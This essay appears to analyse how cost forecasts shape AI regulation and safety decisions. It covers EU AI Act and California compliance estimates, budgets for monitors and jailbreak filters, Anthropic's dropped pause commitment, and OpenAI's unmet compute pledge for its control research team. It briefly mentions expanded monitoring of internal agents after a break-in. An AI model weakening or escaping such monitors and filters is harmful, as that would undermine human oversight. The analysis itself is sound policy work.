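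Renda and colleagues estimated the number of AI systems in the EU by dividing forecasts of AI spending by €170,000, then multiplied that number by the compliance cost per system. Their higher forecast for 2025 implied about 390,000 systems and a total cost of €11.4 billion. They reduced this total to €726 million by assuming that only 10 percent of systems would be high-risk and deducting the cost of work that companies would do without the law. The same method gave €347 million with the lower spending forecast.

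The best-known cost estimate, €31 billion over five years, is much higher. It comes from Mueller (2021), *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* The consultants' higher estimates for 2021 to 2025 add up to €31.3 billion before two reductions. Counting only the share of systems covered divides that total by 10, and excluding work companies would do anyway divides it by about 1.3, which leaves €2.4 billion.

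The consultants objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), published by CEPS, the research institute that led the study. They pointed out that the main requirements applied only to high-risk systems, and that the 17 percent figure applied only to companies that did not already meet any of them. They accepted that other researchers could reasonably challenge the 10 percent assumption. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Mueller himself said the debate depended on the share of systems that would count as high-risk.

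The dispute was therefore mainly about how many AI systems the law would cover. The €31 billion figure was wrong on that point because it was calculated as if the law regulated every AI system. The share of systems that were high-risk could still be well above 10 percent. Mueller classed about 35 percent of the economy as high-risk, although the draft law covered only particular uses within those sectors. If 35 percent of systems were high-risk, the five-year cost would be about €8.5 billion after deducting the cost of work already being done.

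A second disagreement was about what companies would have spent without the Act. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, a set of documented procedures for checking their products. Renda and colleagues estimated that one would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. Mueller counted this cost. Commission staff said that counting it would be misleading because most companies making AI systems already had a quality management system. Which approach is right depends on the company. A small firm without such a system could spend more on it than on developing the AI, even if the average company spent little.

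The European Commission used the consultants' table in its own impact assessment but estimated a much lower cost per system. It left out human oversight, which it treated as a cost to the system's users. It also left out accuracy and security work, on the grounds that well-run companies already do it. That left about €10,000, which it cut by a third to account for other work companies already do.

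| Calculation for the EU in 2025 | Cost per system | Systems covered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultants' higher forecast, no reductions | €29,277 | 100% | €11.4 billion |
| Consultants' higher forecast, both reductions | €18,629 | 10% | €726 million |
| Commission | €6,000–7,000 | 5–15% | €100–500 million |

The Commission expected outside checks on some systems to cost about another €100 million. The total does not include human oversight, which would cost users €5,000 to €8,000 a year where a system needed it.

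All these totals may leave out recurring costs. Renda and colleagues describe the €29,277 as an annual cost, but they multiply it only by the number of systems developed each year. If every system stayed in use for three years and cost the same to keep compliant each year, the 2025 total would be about 2.2 times as high.

The Commission compared its forecast with spending on the GDPR, the EU's privacy law. In one survey, 40 percent of small and medium-sized firms had spent more than €10,000 on compliance in the first year, and 16 percent had spent more than €50,000. Another report found that the average organisation spent 2,000 to 4,000 hours preparing for the GDPR in meetings alone. That is roughly 6 to 12 times the 343 hours the consultants allowed for all the work on one AI system. The Commission acknowledged that the figures are not directly comparable, because the GDPR applies to a whole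 organisation. The gap is still a reason to suspect that adding up hours task by task underestimates the total.

Industry groups have kept using high figures. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* cites an estimate of €3.3 billion a year from the trade association DIGITALEUROPE. The consultants' higher estimate for 2025 was also €3.3 billion, but it covered the whole world. If DIGITALEUROPE took its figure from that estimate, it overstated the EU's share by a factor of about 4.5. The EU later delayed the high-risk requirements, so nobody can yet measure what full compliance costs.

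### California's rules on automated decisions

The risk assessments were a small part of California's package. Behnke and colleagues forecast that all the new rules would cost $3.5 billion in the first year. About $2.1 billion was for cybersecurity audits, which the California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) expected 25,352 businesses to need, at an average of about $81,000 each. Another $835 million was for rules requiring businesses to tell people when software would make important decisions about them and to let them opt out. These automated-decision rules and the risk assessments together made up only about 30 percent of the total, so the $3.5 billion is a poor estimate of the cost of regulating AI.

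The California Chamber of Commerce, a business group, paid for a critique of the forecast. Genest and Williams (2024), in *Comments on August 2024 CPPA SRIA*, raised three main objections to the costs:

- **Missing businesses.** The forecast counted only businesses with employees in California. Including companies elsewhere that sell to Californians could add several billion dollars in the first year.
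- **Low pay.** The hourly rates left out health insurance, pensions and other benefits. Raising pay by 30 percent would add more than $1 billion.
- **Missing running costs.** The forecast included the programming needed for an opt-out button but not the staff who would then make those decisions by hand.

The first objection is partly about scope. The economists were estimating costs to California businesses, so their total excludes the costs the rules impose on out-of-state companies. The second objection identifies a unit-cost error if the rates did exclude benefits. Rinehart makes a similar point about small businesses, which may have to hire consultants. At a market rate of $148 an hour, a risk assessment would cost $17,760 instead of $6,768.

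The missing running costs could matter most over ten years, because they recur. The economists also applied the 15 to 30 percent assumption to cybersecurity audits, although the draft rules required an audit every year. Under that assumption, an audit that cost $81,000 the first time would cost $12,000 to $24,000 each year after that. Experience with another annual audit suggests a much smaller fall. The average cost of complying with Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act was still about four-fifths of its earlier level after regulators eased the requirements.

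### A cheaper rule is not a better forecast

In May 2025 the agency narrowed its proposal. The revision would cut businesses' first-year costs by about $2.25 billion, or 64 percent, according to Privacy World's *Revised Draft California Privacy Regulations Lessen Impact on Business* (2025). The ten-year cost forecast fell from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025).

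The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025) lists the changes. The agency stopped requiring risk assessments for profiling people to target advertisements, which reduced the number of required assessments. It also shortened what each assessment had to contain and let businesses reuse assessments they had written for other purposes, which reduced the cost of each one. The agency phased in cybersecurity audits over several years, until April 2030. The phase-in moves some costs out of the first year, which may be why the first-year forecast fell by a larger percentage than the ten-year one.

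These changes made the rules cheaper than the less strict alternative the economists considered in 2024, which would have cost about 31 percent less than the original proposal. The agency's director also attributed the lower forecast to the rule changes, according to IAPP's *CPPA board finalizes long awaited ADMT risk assessment rules*. The revision does not show that the first forecast was too high. If the agency kept the same hourly rates, any error in them remains.

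Anyone who later checks the forecast will have to use the revised first-year figure of about $1.3 billion. If businesses actually spend $1.7 billion, for example, the agency will have underestimated the cost of the rules it adopted by almost a quarter, but a comparison with the original $3.5 billion would suggest that it overestimated the cost by a factor of two. Actual costs will take years to emerge, because the first audit requirements start in 2027 and businesses have until the end of that year to complete some of their risk assessments.

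### Laws for the largest developers

Some newer laws apply mainly to the few companies that build the most advanced models. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028. It is too early for full-year cost data on the New York law or the Illinois audits, and SB 53 is only now completing its first year. The EU AI Act also has duties for general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task. Legislators added these duties after the Commission's 2021 assessment, so the forecasts above do not cover them.

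Under President Biden, the US Commerce Department proposed that developers of advanced models and owners of large computing clusters report to it every quarter. It expected a similarly small group, at most 15 companies, to spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on this, or about 333 hours each. The department did not convert the hours into dollars. At $100.61 an hour, the wage for lawyers in the California assessment, the total would be about $503,000 a year, or $33,500 per company.

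Because so few companies would have to report, miscounting them would have a limited effect on the total. If 20 had to report instead of 15, the total would rise by a third. An error in the hours each company spends could be much larger. If each company assigned two full-time employees to the reports, it would spend about 4,000 hours a year, 12 times the forecast. Three trade associations told the department that its estimate was far too low.

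Rinehart checked the hours differently, by asking three AI chatbots to play a compliance officer. They estimated 280, 380 and 1,140 hours for the first year. He takes these and similar answers about California's rules as a sign that official forecasts are too low. This evidence is weak because nobody has compared the chatbots' estimates with actual costs, and their training data may include the same industry complaints.

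The baseline matters even more for these developers than for other companies because their tests cost far more than their reports. The biology trial with 153 novices cost $1.9 million, about 57 times the $33,500 that one company might spend on reporting. If a developer ran such a trial only because of the law, a forecast that counted just the paperwork would miss nearly all the cost.

### Who makes the estimates

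Governments benefit from low cost forecasts for rules they want to adopt, while businesses that would have to comply benefit from high ones. These incentives don't prove that any particular figure is wrong.

The Commission lowered its cost forecast by leaving out human oversight and accuracy work, but raised it by using a high forecast of AI spending and by rounding compliance costs up to 4 to 5 percent of development costs. Compliance costs of €6,000 to €7,000 are only 3.5 to 4.1 percent of the €170,000 development cost. In the assessment California's agency published, Behnke and colleagues forecast that the rules would at first reduce employment by the equivalent of 98,000 full-time jobs and the state's economic output by $27 billion. An agency trying only to make its proposal look cheap would be unlikely to publish those figures.

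The same assessment seems to have greatly overstated the benefits. Genest and Williams found that the economists had miscalculated the average growth of cybercrime losses by dividing the total percentage increase by the number of years, then compounding the result into the future. For corporate data breaches, this gave growth of 66 percent a year instead of 30 percent. Correcting the error cut the forecast of California businesses' losses in 2036 from $105.2 billion to $9.2 billion, which also reduced the savings that the rules could achieve. The Chamber of Commerce had an interest in this finding, but the arithmetic is easy to check and supports it.

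Mueller's choices all raised his estimate. He used the highest spending forecast, counted every system and deducted nothing for existing work. His employer, the Center for Data Innovation, is part of a think tank that Tech Monitor calls pro-industry. Haataja and Bryson call the centre a lobbyist in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, but they also criticise the Commission's own analysis.

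The trade association TechNet has also welcomed one official forecast and disputed another. It welcomed a report by Roland-Holst, Evans and colleagues (2019), from the consultancy that went on to lead the 2024 California assessment, as evidence that complying with an earlier set of privacy rules would cost billions. It later joined the objections that the Commerce Department's estimate of 5,000 hours was too low. TechNet may have been right both times, but both positions matched its members' interests.

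Official forecasts of paperwork are sometimes too low and sometimes too high. Rinehart cites a 2018 review by the audit office GAO of 200 such estimates. One was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours. Many agencies relied on the judgement of individual staff and had few ways to check an estimate once businesses had started filling in the forms.

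## How cost estimates change what is adopted

A wrong cost forecast does the most harm when it changes a decision. A developer or regulator that weighs costs against benefits adopts a measure if its expected benefit exceeds its forecast cost, so a forecast error changes the decision only if the expected benefit lies between the forecast cost and the actual cost.

Suppose a developer will adopt a filter only if it adds no more than 5 percent to the computing bill. This developer would reject the 2025 version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which added about 24 percent, but adopt the version Anthropic tested less than a year later, which added about 1 percent. A developer willing to accept an increase of up to 30 percent would adopt either version.

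The 24 percent estimate was reasonable for the system that existed in 2025, and rejecting that system would have been consistent with a 5 percent limit. But it would be a mistake to assume that the figure for filtering will stay at 24 percent and never estimate it again.

If a cost forecast is too low, a developer may adopt a safety measure it would have turned down had it known the actual cost. For example, it may adopt a filter that it expects to add 2 percent to costs but that adds 8 percent.

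| Forecast cost | Realised cost if adopted | Decision at a 5% limit | Better decision | Does the developer find out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 1% | Reject | Adopt | No |
| 24% | 10% | Reject | Reject | No |
| 2% | 8% | Adopt | Reject | Yes |
| 4% | 1% | Adopt | Adopt | Yes |

In the first row, the developer gives up a benefit worth 5 percent of its computing to save 1 percent, a net loss of 4 points that lasts as long as the rejection stands. In the third row, it loses 3 points, but only until someone sees how much computing the filter uses and withdraws or redesigns it.

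### Why mistaken rejections stay hidden

A measure that nobody adopts has no realised cost to compare with its forecast. This distorts the record even when forecasts are right on average. Suppose 90 safeguards would each cost 4 percent, and forecasts of 2, 4 and 6 percent are equally common. A developer with a 5 percent limit adopts the 60 safeguards with the lower forecasts and rejects the other 30, even though they would also have cost less than its limit.

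The developer's records cover only the 60 safeguards it adopted. These were forecast to cost 3 percent on average but actually cost 4 percent, so the developer concludes that its forecasters are too optimistic. If it raises every future forecast by a third to correct for this, a forecast of 4 percent becomes 5.3 percent, and the developer rejects two thirds of such safeguards instead of one third. Reference-class forecasting can go wrong in this way when the past projects it uses include only those that were approved.

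Researchers who study older regulations face the same limit, since they can compare cost forecasts with outcomes only for rules that took effect. More of those forecasts were too high than too low, even though this selection should make regulators look too optimistic about costs. Overestimates may have been even more common among rules that agencies considered and dropped.

Governments also create gaps in the record when they change or delay a rule, as California did with its privacy rules and the EU did with the AI Act.

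### Safety budgets and outside pressure

Developers rarely judge a safeguard in isolation, because safeguards compete for computing and staff. *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, a post from the nonprofit AI safety group Redwood Research, treats the choice as a budget, with a limit on how much usefulness the developer will give up for safety. People who want more safety can invent measures that give the same protection with less loss of usefulness, or they can persuade the developer to give up more.

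In a budget, an error about one measure can change the fate of another. Suppose the developer will spend 5 percent of its computing on three possible measures, whose benefits add up:

| Measure | Forecast cost | Incidents prevented per year |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 4% | 20 |
| Filter | 3% | 12 |
| Extra testing | 1% | 3 |

The best choice within the budget is the monitor and the extra testing, which together prevent 23 incidents a year. If the filter's actual cost is 1 percent, the monitor and the filter would fit within the budget and prevent 32. Overestimating the filter's cost therefore leads to nine more incidents a year, and money goes to testing, whose own forecast was correct.

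Redwood Research thinks the budget model works well when whoever chooses the measures wants to reduce risk at the lowest cost. One example is a developer that takes the danger seriously but is rushing to stay ahead of a rival. Another is a company's staff, when they can win concessions up to some total cost, for instance by threatening to quit, and can choose which ones.

Redwood Research thinks the model works badly when a company acts under pressure from people with other beliefs or priorities, such as regulators, the public or poorly informed employees. The company then looks for the least costly measures that will satisfy those people. How easily they can understand and verify a measure may matter more than how much risk it removes. In the example, the company might drop the monitor and pay for the extra testing because it can publish the test results, and a better forecast of the monitor's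 cost would not change that choice.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) gives reasons to think that pressure can work better than this. Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies, in which a company says which safeguards it needs before it builds more capable models, and he later led the 2026 revision of Anthropic's. He believes that Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks without its policy. Researchers prioritized the company's jailbreak filters, the Constitutional Classifiers, largely because of the policy. It also helped get busy people across the company to fit the filters into products, handle complaints and judge requests for exemptions.

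Anthropic deployed the filters in the opening example when they were still fairly expensive, and their cost fell as it kept working on them. A company that applied a strict 5 percent limit in early 2025 would have had less reason to do the engineering that brought the cost down.

Karnofsky also reports that policymakers "care enormously" about which safety practices are feasible without unduly slowing the industry. He thinks governments can much more easily require what developers already do. If so, cost still matters a great deal under political pressure, and what a measure actually cost one company can influence what lawmakers ask of the others.

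Karnofsky's account does support Redwood Research on another point. He is unsure whether making models resist jailbreaks on a few topics deserved all the effort it received. He also worries that Anthropic's focus on preventing theft of its models, including by limiting how fast data can leave its systems, led it to neglect duller security work that would have protected against more kinds of attack. The policy led Anthropic to adopt safety measures, but other measures might have improved safety more for the same cost.

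### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, required stricter safeguards for more capable models. The company said it would pause development or deployment if it could not put them in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the commitment to pause.

Cost was part of the stated reason. Anthropic (2026) reported that it had introduced its existing enhanced protections, including the Constitutional Classifiers, "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". It warned that costs might not stay reasonable for more capable models, and that some of the safeguards in its old policy might be impossible without collective action. As an example, it cited the research organisation RAND, which had judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

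According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that the company's models would cross the next thresholds within about two years. He saw no plausible way to meet the expected security standard in that time without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change mainly to competition. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the cautious developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

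On this argument, the cost of a safeguard to one company depends on what its rivals do. Suppose a safeguard costs a company 3 percent of its revenue directly, and customers who leave for less restricted rivals would cost it another 10 percent if no rival followed. If a share *s* of the rivals adopt the same safeguard and the loss shrinks in proportion, the total is

$$3 + 10(1 - s)\ \text{percent.}$$

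A company willing to accept a cost of 5 percent would adopt the measure only if at least 80 percent of its rivals did too. A cost forecast of 13 percent would be right for a company acting alone, but more than four times the actual cost if a law bound every company.

Nobody has tested Anthropic's forecast. According to the policy, the situation it describes, in which one developer pauses while others continue without strong protections, "has not yet arisen". OpenAI's two-week halt to some of its training in the summer of 2026 provides a little evidence about short delays, but hardly any about a pause of several years. Anthropic has withdrawn the commitment, so its old policy will not provide the data needed to test the forecast.

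The simple adoption rule treats the benefit of a safeguard as a separate estimate, but Karnofsky describes how people who expect a safeguard to be very expensive have a reason to conclude that they don't need it. Under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced the company to pause, and Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He does not think the company made unreasonable calls. Even so, a high cost forecast can lead people to lower their estimate of the risk, so that rejecting the safeguard looks justified by both its high cost and its low benefit.

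The critics mostly accepted that acting alone is expensive but objected to Anthropic's response. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models that pose unacceptable risks, and fear that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their commitments. They add that a company that believes only collective action will work should push harder for regulation than Anthropic does. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders consider the commitments broken and now expect Anthropic to make no safety effort that would interfere much with its business plans.

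People also disagree about how firm the commitment had been. Williams and Freund point to an escape clause that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same abilities without equivalent safeguards. One participant in the discussion of Karnofsky's post replied that a promise to delay "if needed" would be an odd way of saying the delay depended on rivals. Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and on balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. If they are right, the forecast cost had weakened the commitment long before Anthropic removed it.

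### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. It promised the work 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. This pledge was a budget, set before the company knew which projects would use it or what other work they would displace.

Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, that it never received close to the promised 20 percent and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 in May 2024, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. A later *New Yorker* investigation, summarised by Tech Brew, put the team's share at 1 to 2 percent, on the company's oldest hardware. OpenAI has disputed parts of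 that account.

The promise was hard to check because OpenAI never explained how to measure it. One of Kahn's sources listed several possible readings:

| Reading of the pledge | Share due in the first year |
|---|---|
| 20% in each of four years | 20% |
| 5% in each of four years | 5% |
| A little at first and most of it in the fourth year | 1–2% |

All three shares refer to the computing OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The *New Yorker*'s 1 to 2 percent is a share of the computing the company had while the team existed, which was probably more than in July 2023. If it had grown by half, the team's share would equal 1.5 to 3 percent of the July 2023 amount, which is still too little for the first two readings but enough for the third. Under the third reading, OpenAI would then have had to give the team roughly 11 to 16 percent in the fourth year, but the team no longer existed by then.

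These reports do not establish that OpenAI underestimated what the pledge would take away from its products. The company published no estimate of this, and Kahn's sources gave other explanations. Several thought the team lost its only member with enough influence to argue for computing when Sutskever, a co-founder, fell out with chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023. One said the shortages had started earlier. Both versions fit Redwood Research's description of a budget that depends on bargaining inside the company. OpenAI reassessed computing allocations every quarter, so the team had to win its share each time.

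OpenAI accepted a large computing cost three years later, when it expanded monitoring of its internal agents after the break-in at Hugging Face. The incident probably did more to change the decision than any cost estimate, because it raised the benefit the company expected from monitoring.

### What experts thought was feasible

Calling a measure feasible can mean that engineers know how to build it or that a company can afford to use it. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer et al., 2024) reports a late-2024 survey of 76 experts on 27 safety measures. The experts rated how well each measure would reduce four kinds of risk, including attacks with biological weapons and disruption of critical services, and could mark any measure as not technically feasible.

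For each measure, at least 91 percent of the experts treated it as feasible, so no more than about seven people marked it as infeasible. Support for the measures' effectiveness varied more. Depending on the risk, 70 to 91 percent agreed that reporting safety incidents would help, and 51 to 84 percent agreed that filtering inputs and outputs would.

The feasibility figure is weak evidence about cost. Experts who had no opinion on feasibility could leave the option unmarked, and Uuk and colleagues counted them among those who thought the measure feasible. Only six people in the sample (7.9 percent) worked in industry. The researchers also assumed that the law would require each measure, that companies would carry it out well and that competent regulators would oversee it. They did not examine practical obstacles such as limited resources, which they left to future research.

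An early prototype of Anthropic's classifiers was technically feasible, but it refused about 44 percent of traffic. "Advanced information security", another measure in the survey, could mean anything from protections that companies already have to a level that RAND considers currently impossible. To learn whether companies would adopt a measure, a regulator would have to ask about a particular version at a particular cost.

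### Finding out before deciding

A company that is unsure how much a safeguard would cost can try it on a small scale first. Suppose the developer with the 5 percent limit thinks a filter has a 30 percent chance of adding 1 percent to its computing costs and a 70 percent chance of adding 24 percent. The expected increase is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 24, or 17.1 percent, so without a trial the developer would reject the filter. Running it on one request in twenty for a month would add at most 1.2 percent to that month's computing costs, or 0.1 percent to the year's. If the trial showed that the increase was only 1 percent, the developer could use the filter for 4 points a year less than its limit. A 30 percent chance of that gain is worth 1.2 points, twelve times the most the trial could cost.

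Even a 3 percent chance of the lower cost would justify the trial if the developer already had a working filter, but building a filter could cost far more than the month of computing. A trial also measures only the current version, so a developer needs to repeat it when the technology changes. A trial in early 2025, for example, would have confirmed that Anthropic's filters were expensive at the time. Some measures cannot be usefully tested on a small scale, as a two-week pause does not show what a two-year pause would cost.

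Stating forecasts as ranges would help a developer decide when a trial is needed. The developer needs a trial only if the range includes the highest cost it would accept. With errors as large as those Simpson found in older regulations, the actual cost after a forecast of 24 percent could be anywhere from about 2 to 115 percent. A developer with a 5 percent limit could decide without a trial only if the forecast were below about 1 percent or above 55 percent. AI developers can probably forecast more accurately using measurements from live traffic, but they would need a published record of errors to show it.

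Anthropic's new policy requires the company to issue a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining how its safeguards have changed and which of its public safety goals it missed. The first, *Risk Report* (2026), concluded that the company's continued development of AI passed "a societal cost-benefit test". But Anthropic's list of what the reports must contain does not include the cost of each safeguard. If the reports also gave the overhead expected when each safeguard was adopted and the actual overhead since, outsiders could check the forecasts. Anthropic could state both as percentages without revealing how much computing it uses.

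Publication can also affect decisions directly. After Anthropic published a report on its safeguards in 2025, Karnofsky often heard colleagues point out that if they changed a filter, they would have to explain the change in the next update. Williams and Freund note the weakness that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. Its policy requires outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information.

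A review clause, which commits a company or government to reconsider a decision on a set date, can correct for cost estimates that were too high or too low. In practice, adopted measures get most of the attention. For example, after researchers complained, Anthropic agreed within a day to make Fable 5's hidden restriction visible, but nobody complains about the cost of a safeguard that a company rejected two years ago. A useful clause would therefore list rejected measures with the forecasts that ruled them out, and require a new estimate when a forecast is out of date.

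Review clauses can also let companies abandon expensive promises. Anthropic says in its policy that it will "strive to avoid" making its goals less ambitious simply because it cannot achieve them, which leaves the judgement to Anthropic. It has revised the policy often, reaching version 3.3 three months after version 3.0. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could commit to a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals. That would protect the budget while leaving the company free to drop a measure that proved too expensive. Judging by OpenAI's pledge, such a minimum also needs a stated total, a yearly schedule and someone outside the team's management to report whether the company paid it.

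Companies can also learn from one another's costs. Under its new policy, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match a rival's safeguard if there is strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better than its own and that Anthropic could introduce it at a similar or lower cost. It would not necessarily delay a model to do so. If a rival has kept a measure that Anthropic rejected, the rival's costs could show that the rejection was a mistake, but only if the rival publishes them.
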